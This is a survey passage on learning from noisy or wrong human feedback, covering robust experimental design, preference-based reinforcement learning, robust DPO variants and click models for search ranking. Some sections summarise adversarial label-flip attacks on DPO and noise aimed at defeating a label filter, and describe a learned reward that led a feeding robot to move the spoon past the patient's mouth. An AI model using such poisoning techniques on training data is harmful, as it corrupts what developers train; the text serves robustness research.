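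The test used film ratings from 300 users, with 30 films recommended per round. For the first 25 rounds, the feedback followed a different set of preferences, as it might if someone else borrowed the account. Under these conditions, the modified method was much more accurate than C2UCB. When the feedback followed the same preferences throughout, the modified method was at least as good in most versions, so the protection did little harm.

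The counterexample requires departures arranged to mislead the algorithm, which ordinary users would rarely produce. In 2025, Xu and co-authors studied a milder case, in which an algorithm learns from comparisons made by people whose errors fade with experience. They assumed that the distortion at comparison t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ − 1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means faster improvement. Over T comparisons, total regret must grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, and their algorithm's regret grows at nearly this rate. If ρ is at most 0.5, √T is the larger term, so early mistakes don't worsen the long-run growth of regret. With ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 comparisons, √T is 100 and T^ρ is 1,000, so the term due to the user's mistakes is larger.

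### Choosing questions when the model may be wrong

Recent work on experimental design tries to build such protection into the choice of questions. Tang and colleagues start from an exact breakdown of a learner's prediction error. Call the gap between the truth and the best available model the model error, and the gap between that best model and what the learner actually estimates the estimation error. Averaged over the questions of interest,

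total squared error = (model error)² + (estimation error)² + 2·(model error)·(estimation error).

The last term can be negative. Suppose the best available model predicts a value that is 0.10 too high. If limited data puts the learner's estimate 0.05 below that prediction, the total error is 0.05, but if it puts the estimate 0.05 above, the error is 0.15. Information gain doesn't account for this term or for whether the questions resemble those that matter later. Tang and colleagues propose a rule that takes both into account along with information. In their experiments, it beat rules based on information alone, representativeness alone, or the two together. However, the direction of the learner's model error is unknown and has to be approximated.

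*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent, called nature, that can alter the assumed model to make the answer as uninformative as possible. Nature has a limited budget for these alterations. Without a limit, it could make the answers independent of the user's preferences, and every question would look equally useless. The designer picks the question that remains most informative under the worst alteration within the budget.

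The approach closest to a wrong model of user noise comes from Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*. It targets outliers and wrong assumptions about the distribution of errors, and it changes both the update and the choice of question. The learner replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−ω·loss).

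The number ω sets how much influence each answer has. With ω = 1 and the usual logarithmic loss, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Barlas and colleagues illustrate the method with a search for two hidden objects using signal measurements, some of which are corrupted. The standard method failed to find both objects, while theirs explored more widely and located them. They report that their method performs about as well as standard design when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

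The main loss used by Barlas and colleagues requires measurements on a continuous scale, so it can't be applied directly to choices between two options. A simpler version keeps the logarithmic loss and sets ω below 1, which discounts every answer. With ω = 0.5, a learner that assumes 85% accuracy would multiply the odds by √5.67 ≈ 2.4 after each answer, instead of 5.67. For a Boltzmann user with β = 1, the smaller factor is closer to the correct value of 1.11 when the gap is 0.1, but further from the correct value of 148 when the gap is 5. A uniform discount therefore reduces false confidence on near-ties but also makes the learner learn less from reliable answers on clear pairs. The designer also has to choose ω before the user answers anything, and Barlas and colleagues note that few methods exist for doing so.

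## Reinforcement learning from comparisons with the wrong kind of error

In most of the experiments described so far, the learner had to estimate only a few numbers. Deep reinforcement learning represents the reward with a neural network, and an agent then searches for behaviour that the network scores highly. Wrong labels can distort the network's scores, and the agent may then seek out situations where those scores are far too high.

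### Six simulated users

B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, has four tasks. In two, a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. Six simulated users compare short clips of the agent's behaviour.

| User | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with more true reward |
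| Stoc | Boltzmann user with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Same as Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Same as Oracle, but declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Same as Oracle, but calls the clips equally good if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip (discount factor 0.9) |

The thresholds for "enough" and "close" change as the agent improves. Both are 10% of the average reward that the agent currently earns over the length of a clip.

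Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, both of which fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers no matter which user gave them. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the first queries, so that the first clips are varied, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward network changes. They ran each algorithm ten times per setting and reported the average score of the middle half of the runs, relative to the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

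Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal users but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal users were more helpful than Oracle, which picks a winner even when the clips are almost equally good.

Stoc answers by the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes, so the poor results with Stoc come from the noise itself rather than from mismatch. The learner's choice of questions may have made them worse. In these tests, it asked about pairs on which its three reward networks disagreed. Such pairs are probably closer than average, and Stoc errs most on close pairs.

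The learner's noise model is wrong for Mistake, a user who errs at a constant rate. But Lee and colleagues never gave a learner the correct model of a user's errors, so it is unknown how much the mismatch hurts performance. They suggest estimating the user's type of irrationality as future work.

Label smoothing, which trains the network to predict the chosen clip with 95% probability instead of 100%, gave marginal gains over five runs on Walker with the Mistake user. Smoothing stops the network from becoming extremely confident, but it treats right and wrong labels alike.

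### Finding and reversing suspect labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, extended PEBBLE with a filter that tries to tell right labels from wrong ones. Before each update, the learner computes how surprising each label is to its reward network, as −ln(predicted probability of that label). It then treats the label in one of three ways:

- If the surprise is below a moving threshold, the learner trusts the label.
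- If the surprise is above 3·ln 10 ≈ 6.9, meaning that the network gave the label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the learner reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
- Otherwise, the learner leaves the label out of this update.

RIME bases its moving threshold on how small the loss on a flipped label can be. If the network gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, it gives the flipped version at most 10%, so a flipped label has a loss of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. RIME calculates the threshold from the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update, then adds an allowance for fluctuations that shrinks as training goes on.

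A filter like this will discard correct labels unless the network makes reasonable predictions from the start. RIME therefore gives the network a warm start by training it, before the first question, to predict the agent's exploration bonus.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with the Mistake user, at five error rates up to 30% and with ten runs each. Averaged over the error rates, RIME earned a return of 838 on Walker, against 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on Quadruped, against 209. On the button-pressing task, it succeeded in 86% of attempts, against 50% for PEBBLE. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run fast, it did no better than PEBBLE (602 against 605).

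On Walker with 30% errors, they also compared RIME with simpler remedies and with parts of itself:

| Method | Return on Walker, 30% errors |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 |
| PEBBLE, dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 |
| RIME without the filter | 483 |
| RIME without the warm start | 457 |
| RIME | 741 |

Neither the filter nor the warm start helped much on its own. RIME also needed plenty of data at this error rate. With half as many comparisons, its return fell from 741 to 493.

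The method relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80 of the labels on 100 similar pairs agree with one another. The network learns from this majority, and the other 20 labels conflict with what it has learned. But if all the errors fall on one kind of pair that makes up a fifth of the data, every label on those pairs is wrong. These labels agree with one another, so the network learns the reversed preference and the filter cannot detect the errors.

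Flipped labels on close pairs are hard to detect however the errors arise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) covers Bradley–Terry answers, some of which were later reversed. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap and has to judge from a single label whether it was reversed, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo et al. prove that this person will be wrong at least as often as a Boltzmann user with β = 1 is on the same pair, which is nearly half the time when the gap is small.

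RIME can cope with some errors that depend on the content of the clips. With the Myopic user on Walker, its return over five runs was 952, compared with 763 for PEBBLE. It also outperformed PEBBLE in a small test with five students as users. But Cheng and colleagues used only random flips when they varied the error rate, and they acknowledge that B-Pref's simulated errors may differ from those of real people.

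### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that fall on particular kinds of pair. Their simulated user starts from error-free answers and reverses a fixed share of them (10%, 20%, 30% or 40%). They varied how the user picks the answers to reverse.

- Uniform noise reverses answers at random, as the Mistake user does.
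- Distance noise reverses answers about the clips that are most alike in their recorded states and actions. A variant, VAE noise, measures likeness with a compressed description of each clip that a neural network has learned.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the clips differ in the force that the robot applies at its joints.
- Uncertainty noise reverses answers about the clips to which the learner's own reward network currently gives nearly equal totals.
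- Adversarial noise targets RIME's filter. It reverses an answer where the wrong label would surprise the network least.
- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted mix of uncertainty and either distance, VAE distance or magnitude.

The main experiments used Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, with five runs per setting. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of RIME's final return when 40% of labels were wrong.

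| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 ± 104 | 309 ± 102 | 102 ± 25 |
| Distance | 360 ± 166 | 270 ± 161 | 89 ± 53 |
| VAE | 94 ± 90 | 212 ± 107 | 130 ± 45 |
| Magnitude | 271 ± 221 | 114 ± 68 | 107 ± 56 |
| Uncertainty | 113 ± 125 | 2 ± 5 | 120 ± 93 |
| Adversarial | 217 ± 112 | 26 ± 36 | 79 ± 42 |
| Distance hybrid | 170 ± 170 | 0 ± 0 | 91 ± 46 |
| VAE hybrid | 84 ± 34 | 251 ± 150 | 120 ± 56 |
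| Magnitude hybrid | 90 ± 64 | 79 ± 73 | 58 ± 33 |

Because the share of wrong labels is the same in every row, the differences within a column come from where the errors fall and from chance. On HalfCheetah, the return drops from 309 with uniform noise to about 0 with distance-hybrid noise. On Walker, it rises from 120 with uniform noise to 360 with distance noise. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs, especially on HalfCheetah. Many of the other differences are not, particularly on Quadruped, where RIME learned little under any kind of noise. With 10% uniform noise, its return there was 575.

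Feature-dependent noise was usually worse than uniform noise, but this depended on the task. Across all four error rates, it led to a lower mean return in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and only 11 of 32 on Walker. Li and colleagues also compared five kinds of noise with uniform noise on three robot-arm tasks. With 10% errors, all 15 means were lower than under uniform noise. With 40% errors, 11 of the 15 were lower, and magnitude noise was less harmful than uniform noise on all three tasks.

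Li and colleagues explain that distance noise has a mild effect because similar clips tend to earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them misleads the learner only slightly. Uncertainty noise can mislead the learner more because it selects clips to which the reward network gives equal totals, and early in training those clips may have very different true rewards.

Some of these users are a harsher test than a confused person would be. Under uncertainty noise, for example, the user gives the wrong answer on every pair below the threshold. Someone who cannot tell two clips apart would be right half the time, and would have to guess on 80% of all pairs to reach a 40% error rate. For magnitude-hybrid noise, Li and colleagues also tried several weights and picked one for each task and error rate, so those results may overstate the harm from a typical mix.

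### Does the filter still help?

Li and colleagues ran most of the same tests with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that have no defence against wrong labels. RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where its reward networks disagree, and SURF creates extra training labels from the network's own predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that methods without noise handling beat RIME in most settings.

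The reported mean returns support this only in part. Seven kinds of feature-dependent noise, four error rates and three tasks give 84 settings, and at least one of the three other methods beat RIME in 45 of them. But RIME came first in the other 39, and it would come first in only a quarter of the settings if all four methods were equally good.

A comparison with PEBBLE alone is more informative, because RIME is PEBBLE with the filter and the warm start added.

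| Task | Settings in which RIME beat PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Walker | 20 of 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 24 of 28 |

RIME's additions therefore usually helped on two tasks and usually hurt on the third. On HalfCheetah with 40% errors, PEBBLE earned 280 under distance-hybrid noise and 188 under uncertainty noise, while RIME earned 0 and 2. This is probably because the filter treats labels that agree with the network as correct. Once the network has learned a reversed preference, the filter discards or reverses the correct labels that could have fixed it.

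None of these methods had a correct model of where the errors fell, so the cost of mismatch is unknown here too.

### A vision-language model as the user

Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models from 2025, to see what kind of errors such a model makes. The model compared two images and chose which was closer to the goal. They measured the error rate of each model size, then trained another agent with uniform noise at the same rate. In CartPole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and returns closer to zero are better.

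| CartPole | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Return with the model's answers | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with uniform noise at the same rate | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong nearly half the time, but its answers did far less harm than random errors at the same rate. Most of its mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its answers about clearly different images could still guide the agent. A user who errs at random on 46% of pairs gives hardly any information about any of them.

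The rest of the evidence is mixed. On CartPole, uniform noise did less harm than the larger models' errors. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, uniform noise led to higher returns at two of the three model sizes, but no agent learned to solve the task. The larger models had only one run each. The model could also answer "no difference", and the learner discarded those pairs, so the two conditions differed in more than which pairs were labelled wrongly.

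### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* trained reward networks on fixed sets of comparisons, then trained agents to optimise the learned rewards. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. A network trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons predicted 97.6% of new ones correctly, but the agent that optimised its reward succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for an agent trained on the true reward.

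In nearly all the clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned the shortcut of rewarding a decrease in the signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance keeps decreasing after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, which had hardly covered such movements.

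Noisy answers made such failures worse. The Boltzmann user described earlier, whose answers led to far worse behaviour without lowering test accuracy, had mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons. Networks trained on more comparisons reached a validation accuracy of 99.5%, but led to worse behaviour than networks trained on fewer comparisons, which reached 98.5%.

This user again follows the learner's own formula, so a wrong noise model cannot be the cause. Noise seems to make the network rely more on features that just happen to accompany reward. On the feeding task, the researchers used a KL divergence to measure how much the situations the agent reached differed from those in the training data. When the network's inputs included irrelevant features, such as the robot's joint angles, noisy answers raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2. Without those features, it rose only from 7.0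 to 8.0. On another task, with the largest dataset, the divergence was slightly lower with noisy answers, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Learners such as PEBBLE keep collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which gives the user a chance to correct a shortcut. The user has no such chance when the set of comparisons is fixed.

### Correcting for flips in language-model training

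Developers often fine-tune language models on a fixed set of comparisons too. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward network. It treats the change in a response's log-probability during fine-tuning as that response's reward. For a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the implied reward gap is

m = λ · [ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))],

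where π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref and λ are, as before, the reference model's probability and the strength of the drift penalty. DPO assumes Bradley–Terry answers, so it minimises the loss L(m) = −ln σ(m).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add one assumption, that after the annotator has answered, something reverses the answer with a known probability ε. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, uses the loss

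[(1 − ε)·L(m) − ε·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the original answers. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other, which amounts to label smoothing.

An example shows how the three losses differ. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and 10% of the answers are then reversed. The data favour A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. With unlimited answers about this pair and the right ε, the three methods would learn these preferences:

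| Method | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74% |
| cDPO | 69% |
| rDPO | 80% |

Smoothing thus moves the estimate further from the truth. It can still help in practice because most datasets contain only one answer per pair, and smoothing keeps the model from becoming extremely confident in it.

The correction in rDPO depends on an accurate estimate of the flip rate ε. If the developer assumes 20% when the real rate is 10%, rDPO learns a preference of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. If the developer assumes 30%, the formula gives an impossible 110%, and training pushes the reward gap up without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs and choose ε by cross-validation in practice.

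Flips slow learning even when ε is correct. The bound on rDPO's error contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the higher rate requires 16 times as much data for the same guarantee. In experiments with film reviews and dialogues from Anthropic, rDPO was more robust to added flips than DPO and cDPO.

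### When the flips are not random

A single flip rate cannot describe errors that are common on some pairs and rare on others. Suppose annotators prefer A 80% of the time on every pair, but flips affect 40% of the answers on half of the pairs and none on the rest. With ε set to the average flip rate of 20%, rDPO learns a preference of 60% on the first half and 100% on the second. The average is still the correct 80%, but the learned preference is off by 20 percentage points on every pair.

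*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that a noise-corrected loss did well under random flips but lost this advantage when an attacker chose which labels to flip. The correction cancels errors only if the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the pair. Another method gives more weight to pairs that are easy for the model, which can backfire if the attacker targets those pairs. Two methods designed for shifts in the data were more stable but did worse than ordinary DPO on clean data.

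In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several losses with label flips that depended on the pair. A logistic model gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length, and they reversed the label whenever this probability exceeded 0.8. Their own method, FA-DPO, also uses a logistic model to estimate each pair's flip probability. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on Anthropic's HH Golden dataset. Accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons that the trained model gets right. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those from before this training, with ties counted as half.

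| Method | Accuracy, 10% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.5% | 83.5% | 58.6% | 27% |
| cDPO | 93.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% | 49% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 87.8% | 56.8% | 54% |
| FA-DPO | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 79% |

At low flip rates, rDPO was more accurate than DPO even though its noise model was wrong. At 40%, it was slightly less accurate than DPO but had twice the win rate, so accuracy again predicted behaviour poorly. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, rDPO's accuracy at 40% flips was 47.7%, which is below chance.

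Here, unlike in B-Pref, one learner had nearly the right noise model. The gap between FA-DPO and the other methods therefore shows roughly how much a wrong noise model hurts performance, and at high flip rates the gap is very large. But the test favoured FA-DPO, because the simulated flips came from the same kind of formula that the method fits. Xu and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the features related to length, but its estimated flip probabilities still explained 87% of the variation in the real ones.

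The advantage was much smaller when Xu and colleagues added no flips, leaving only the errors already in the data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy was then 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but their win rates were practically equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%.

Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assuming a formula for where the flips occur. A weight of 1 means full trust, ½ means the label carries no information, and 0 means the learner reverses the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels the model strongly contradicts and retraining with the new weights. When 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning labels were flipped, the method's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels.

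Luo and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that the method can identify flips on sufficiently clear pairs even if the flips depend on the pair's content. The proof requires the initial DPO fit to point in the right direction. If errors on one kind of pair are frequent enough to reverse what the model first learns about it, the method has the same problem as RIME, because the model then contradicts the correct labels.

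## Search engines that learn from clicks

Search engines can learn what people want by recording which results they click. Clicks are easy to collect, but they are noisy evidence of preference. People may click a poor result because its summary looked promising, or miss a good one because they never scrolled down to it. A learner therefore needs a model of how users click, called a click model.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) is an early simulation study of this problem. Radlinski and Joachims chose simulation partly because tests with real users cover only the behaviour of the engine's own users, and drive those users away if a method works badly. Their simulated user reads the results from the top, clicks on those that seem relevant enough, and stops when they run out of patience. They based this simulated user on an eye-tracking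 study of 36 students, who usually looked at the top two results and clicked the first far more often than any other.

The learner treated a clicked result as probably better than the results above it that the user skipped. Radlinski and Joachims made the user's judgement progressively noisier, so that 5%, 11%, 18% and finally 48% of these inferred preferences were wrong. The ranking improved at every noise level, though less at higher ones. They estimated a realistic error rate of about 7% to 14% from disagreements among human judges. They tested only one learner, so it is unknown how much a wrong model of user noise worsens the ranking.

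### Four click models

Later studies mostly use simpler simulated users. In the formulas below, a(d) is the probability that result d appeals to a user who looks at it.

- **Position-based:** The user looks at position k with probability v(k), whatever the other results are, and clicks if the result there appeals. The chance of a click on result d is v(k)·a(d).
- **Cascade:** The user reads from the top, clicks the first appealing result and stops. The chance of a click at position k is a(d_k) multiplied by (1 − a(d_i)) for every position i above it.
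- **Dependent-click:** The user behaves as in the cascade model, but after a click at position k continues reading with probability λ(k).
- **Comparison-based:** The user compares two or three neighbouring results, then clicks one or moves down. A result's chance of a click therefore depends on its neighbours.

The same click can mean different things under different models. If a user clicks only the third result, a cascade learner treats the first two as seen and rejected, while a position-based learner accounts for the chance that the user may not have looked at them.

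### Correcting for what users did not see

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) correct clicks by inverse propensity scoring in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. The learner divides each click by its propensity, the assumed probability that the user looked at that result. Under the position-based model, a result at position k gets a click with probability v(k)·a(d), so dividing by v(k) leaves a(d) on average. The correction works if the propensities are right and no relevant result has a propensity of zero.

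Suppose an engine shows result A first and result B fourth in 1,000 searches. Everyone looks at the first position and a quarter of users look at the fourth. A appeals to 40% of users and B to 60%, so A gets 400 clicks and B gets 150.

| Assumed chance of looking at position 4 | Corrected clicks, A | Corrected clicks, B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 400 | 150 | A |
| 50% | 400 | 300 | A |
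| 25% (correct) | 400 | 600 | B |
| 6.25% | 400 | 2,400 | B |

The order in the last row is right only by luck. If B appealed to just 20% of users, it would receive 50 clicks. Under the same assumption, those would become 800, wrongly putting B first.

Joachims and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of errors in propensity estimates. Overestimating small propensities was tolerable because the learner still made part of the correction, but underestimating them could do harm. An underestimate can give a few clicks, including mistaken ones, arbitrarily large weight, so learners often set a minimum propensity.

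Mistaken clicks are less of a problem in the long run. Joachims and colleagues proved that these clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, provided that users who look at a result click it at one fixed rate if it is relevant and at a lower fixed rate if it is irrelevant. In their simulations, the corrected learner's lead over an uncorrected one grew with the noise, even when 59.8% of clicks were on irrelevant results.

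### Crossing learners with click models

In *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) compared learners that used propensities from the position-based and dependent-click models, testing each on users simulated with both models. Each learner did better on the kind of user it was designed for, and both always did better than a learner with no correction. But the dependent-click learner was given the true values of λ. When it had to estimate them from clicks, it did worse than the position-based learner in one of the six dependent-click settings and had no significant lead in another.

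In *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on two public datasets, Yahoo and MSLR, in which experts had graded each result's relevance to a query. They simulated 20 searches per training query with each of three click models. The ranker that produced the result lists had learned from 1% of the expert grades.

Besides inverse propensity scoring, they tested dual learning, which estimates the propensities and the relevance of results together, using each estimate to correct the other. The table shows nDCG@5, which measures how well the top five results match the expert grades, where 1 is perfect. The row without correction gives the score of the best of three uncorrected learners.

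| Learner | Yahoo: position-based user | Yahoo: dependent-click user | Yahoo: comparison-based user | MSLR: position-based user | MSLR: dependent-click user | MSLR: comparison-based user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.357 | 0.405 | 0.380 |
| Position-based, true propensities | 0.699 | – | – | 0.413 | – | – |
| Position-based, estimated propensities | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.401 |
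| Dependent-click, estimated propensities | 0.681 | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.396 | 0.419 | 0.407 |
| Dual learning, position-based | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.408 | 0.416 | 0.413 |
| Dual learning, dependent-click | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.375 | 0.401 | 0.417 |

On position-based and dependent-click users, propensity scoring gave the best results when it used the right click model and good estimates. But on Yahoo's position-based users, the position-based learner scored 0.638 with poorly estimated propensities, which was worse than no correction, while the dependent-click learner scored 0.681 with the wrong model. When Niu and colleagues measured the propensities by showing results in random order, the position-based learner reached 0.699.

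The two dual learning methods differ only in their click model, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of using the wrong one. With position-based users, the wrong model lowered the score by 0.033 on MSLR and made no difference on Yahoo. With dependent-click users, the wrong model did slightly better than the right one on both datasets.

The two dual learning methods and the dependent-click learner generally beat the uncorrected learners on position-based and dependent-click users, but on MSLR, dependent-click dual learning narrowly failed to beat them on dependent-click users, the type it assumes. Niu and colleagues suggest that dual learning copes with mismatch because it adapts its propensities to the clicks. The dependent-click learner makes only cautious corrections. The first click on a list counts once, as it would without correction, and only later clicks get extra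 weight.

None of the learners was designed for comparison-based users, yet every learner in the table beat the uncorrected ones on these users. The gains ranged from 0.021 to 0.037 on MSLR, but most were about 0.005 on Yahoo. Comparison-based users also favour the top of the list, so a correction based on the wrong model can still remove some of the bias. A further method, propensity ratio scoring, reweights pairs of clicked and unclicked results. It did not beat the best uncorrected learner on these users.

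### The ranker that collected the clicks

Niu and colleagues also varied the ranker that produced the lists shown to simulated users. They trained a better ranker on 20% of the expert grades and shuffled the search results to different degrees. Every learner in these tests had the right click model, so a mismatch between click models cannot explain the findings.

With the better ranker on Yahoo, position-based dual learning fell slightly behind an uncorrected learner. The two dependent-click methods did about as well as the uncorrected learners or worse. A good ranker already puts most relevant results near the top, so clicks further down are more likely to be mistakes, and the correction gives those clicks the most weight.

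Shuffling the results also favoured the uncorrected learners, which beat all the others when the order was fully random. Every result then has the same chance of appearing in each position, so there is no position bias to remove and the correction mainly adds variance.

Across all the Yahoo scores, the degree of shuffling accounted for about 27% of the variation, the ranker's quality for 14% and the choice of simulated user for 3%. On MSLR, shuffling accounted for 16%, ranker quality for 5% and the simulated user for 18%. The figure for the user reflects how much the users differ in how easy they are to learn from on average. It doesn't measure the effect of mismatch, which depends on the combination of learner and user. The analysis counted the effects of those combinations as unexplained variation.

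The ranker also matters when the click model is wrong. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies two-tower models, which estimate relevance in one part and the effect of position in another. The ranker has no effect on the estimates if the model can represent the true click probabilities and the data determine its parameters. If the model is misspecified, the ranker can worsen the model's bias, because the positions the ranker assigns may correlate with the model's errors. Like the similar result of Pukdee and colleagues for the Bradley–Terry model, this result assumes unlimited data. With 20 searches per query, chance can also cause substantial errors.

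### One learner for many click models

Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, designed the BatchRank algorithm for a class of users that includes position-based and cascade users. The main requirements are that a user's attention to a position may depend on which results are above it but not on their order, and that lower positions get no more attention than higher ones. Comparison-based users are outside the class because their clicks also depend on the result below.

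BatchRank learns while it serves users, one query at a time:

1. It puts all candidate results in one batch and shows randomly chosen results from the batch in random order.
2. Once every result has appeared equally often, it calculates each one's click rate and a margin of error.
3. If some results are clearly better than all the others, it splits the batch in two and gives the better group the higher positions. Otherwise, it drops any results that are clearly too weak for the list and collects more clicks.
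4. It repeats the process within each batch.

Showing results in random order spreads the effect of position evenly over them. A result's click rate is its appeal multiplied by the average attention it received, and under the class's assumptions a more appealing result never gets less attention on average. Ranking results by click rate therefore ranks them by appeal, so BatchRank can work without using any propensities.

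Regret here is the expected number of clicks lost compared with always showing the best list. For a list of K positions, L candidate results and T searches, Zoghi and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 192·K³·L·ln T / ((1 − a_max)·Δ_min) + a constant,

where a_max is the highest appeal of any result and Δ_min is the smallest gap in appeal between neighbours among the best K + 1 results. Because regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the average loss per search shrinks towards zero for every user in the class.

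The bound gives little indication of how large the loss is in practice. With K = 5, L = 10, a_max = 0.6, Δ_min = 0.1 and 10 million searches, the bound is about 97 million lost clicks, which is more than the maximum of 50 million clicks that five results per search can produce.

Zoghi and colleagues tested BatchRank on simulated users fitted to click logs for 60 frequent queries from Yandex, a Russian search engine. They compared it with CascadeKL-UCB, an algorithm built for cascade users. CascadeKL-UCB did better on cascade users, but in a sixth of its runs on position-based users, it settled on a worse list and kept losing at least one click per 1,000 searches. By the 2-millionth search, BatchRank was ahead on average on position-based users.

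Few queries are common enough to provide that many searches, and CascadeKL-UCB still did very well on many queries when users didn't behave as it assumes. A third algorithm, which doesn't assume that each result's appeal is independent of the others, did worse than BatchRank in all the experiments.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) aims for a more modest guarantee, that a new ranking will be at least as good as the one in use. An earlier method offered this guarantee only if users followed the assumed click model. The new method, PRPO, keeps it even if users behave adversarially.

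### Tests on real clicks

Joachims and colleagues also tested their method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated propensities over seven days by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen lower one, then trained on 21 days of clicks. They compared the corrected and uncorrected rankings by merging the two into one list and recording which ranking users' clicks favoured. The corrected ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. A simple position-based model was therefore useful with real people, even though it can match their behaviour only roughly.

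The largest public test was much less favourable. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained on logs of about 1.8 million searches from the Chinese search engine Baidu and scored the rankings against expert grades on 6,985 queries. The table shows DCG@10, which adds up the grades of the top ten results and gives less weight to lower positions. A random order scores 6.69.

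| Training objective | No correction | With correction for position |
|---|---|---|
| Score each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Score the whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which optimises the order of pairs | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The correction changed the score by at most about 0.11, while the choice of objective changed it by up to 0.69. Results were more erratic when Hager and colleagues applied the correction while training a language model from scratch. The best uncorrected model scored 8.48, and propensity scoring with the same objective lowered the score to 7.45.

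Position bias was clearly present, since four ways of measuring it gave similar estimates. Correcting for it improved click predictions but hardly improved the rankings. BM25, a standard formula based on matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks.

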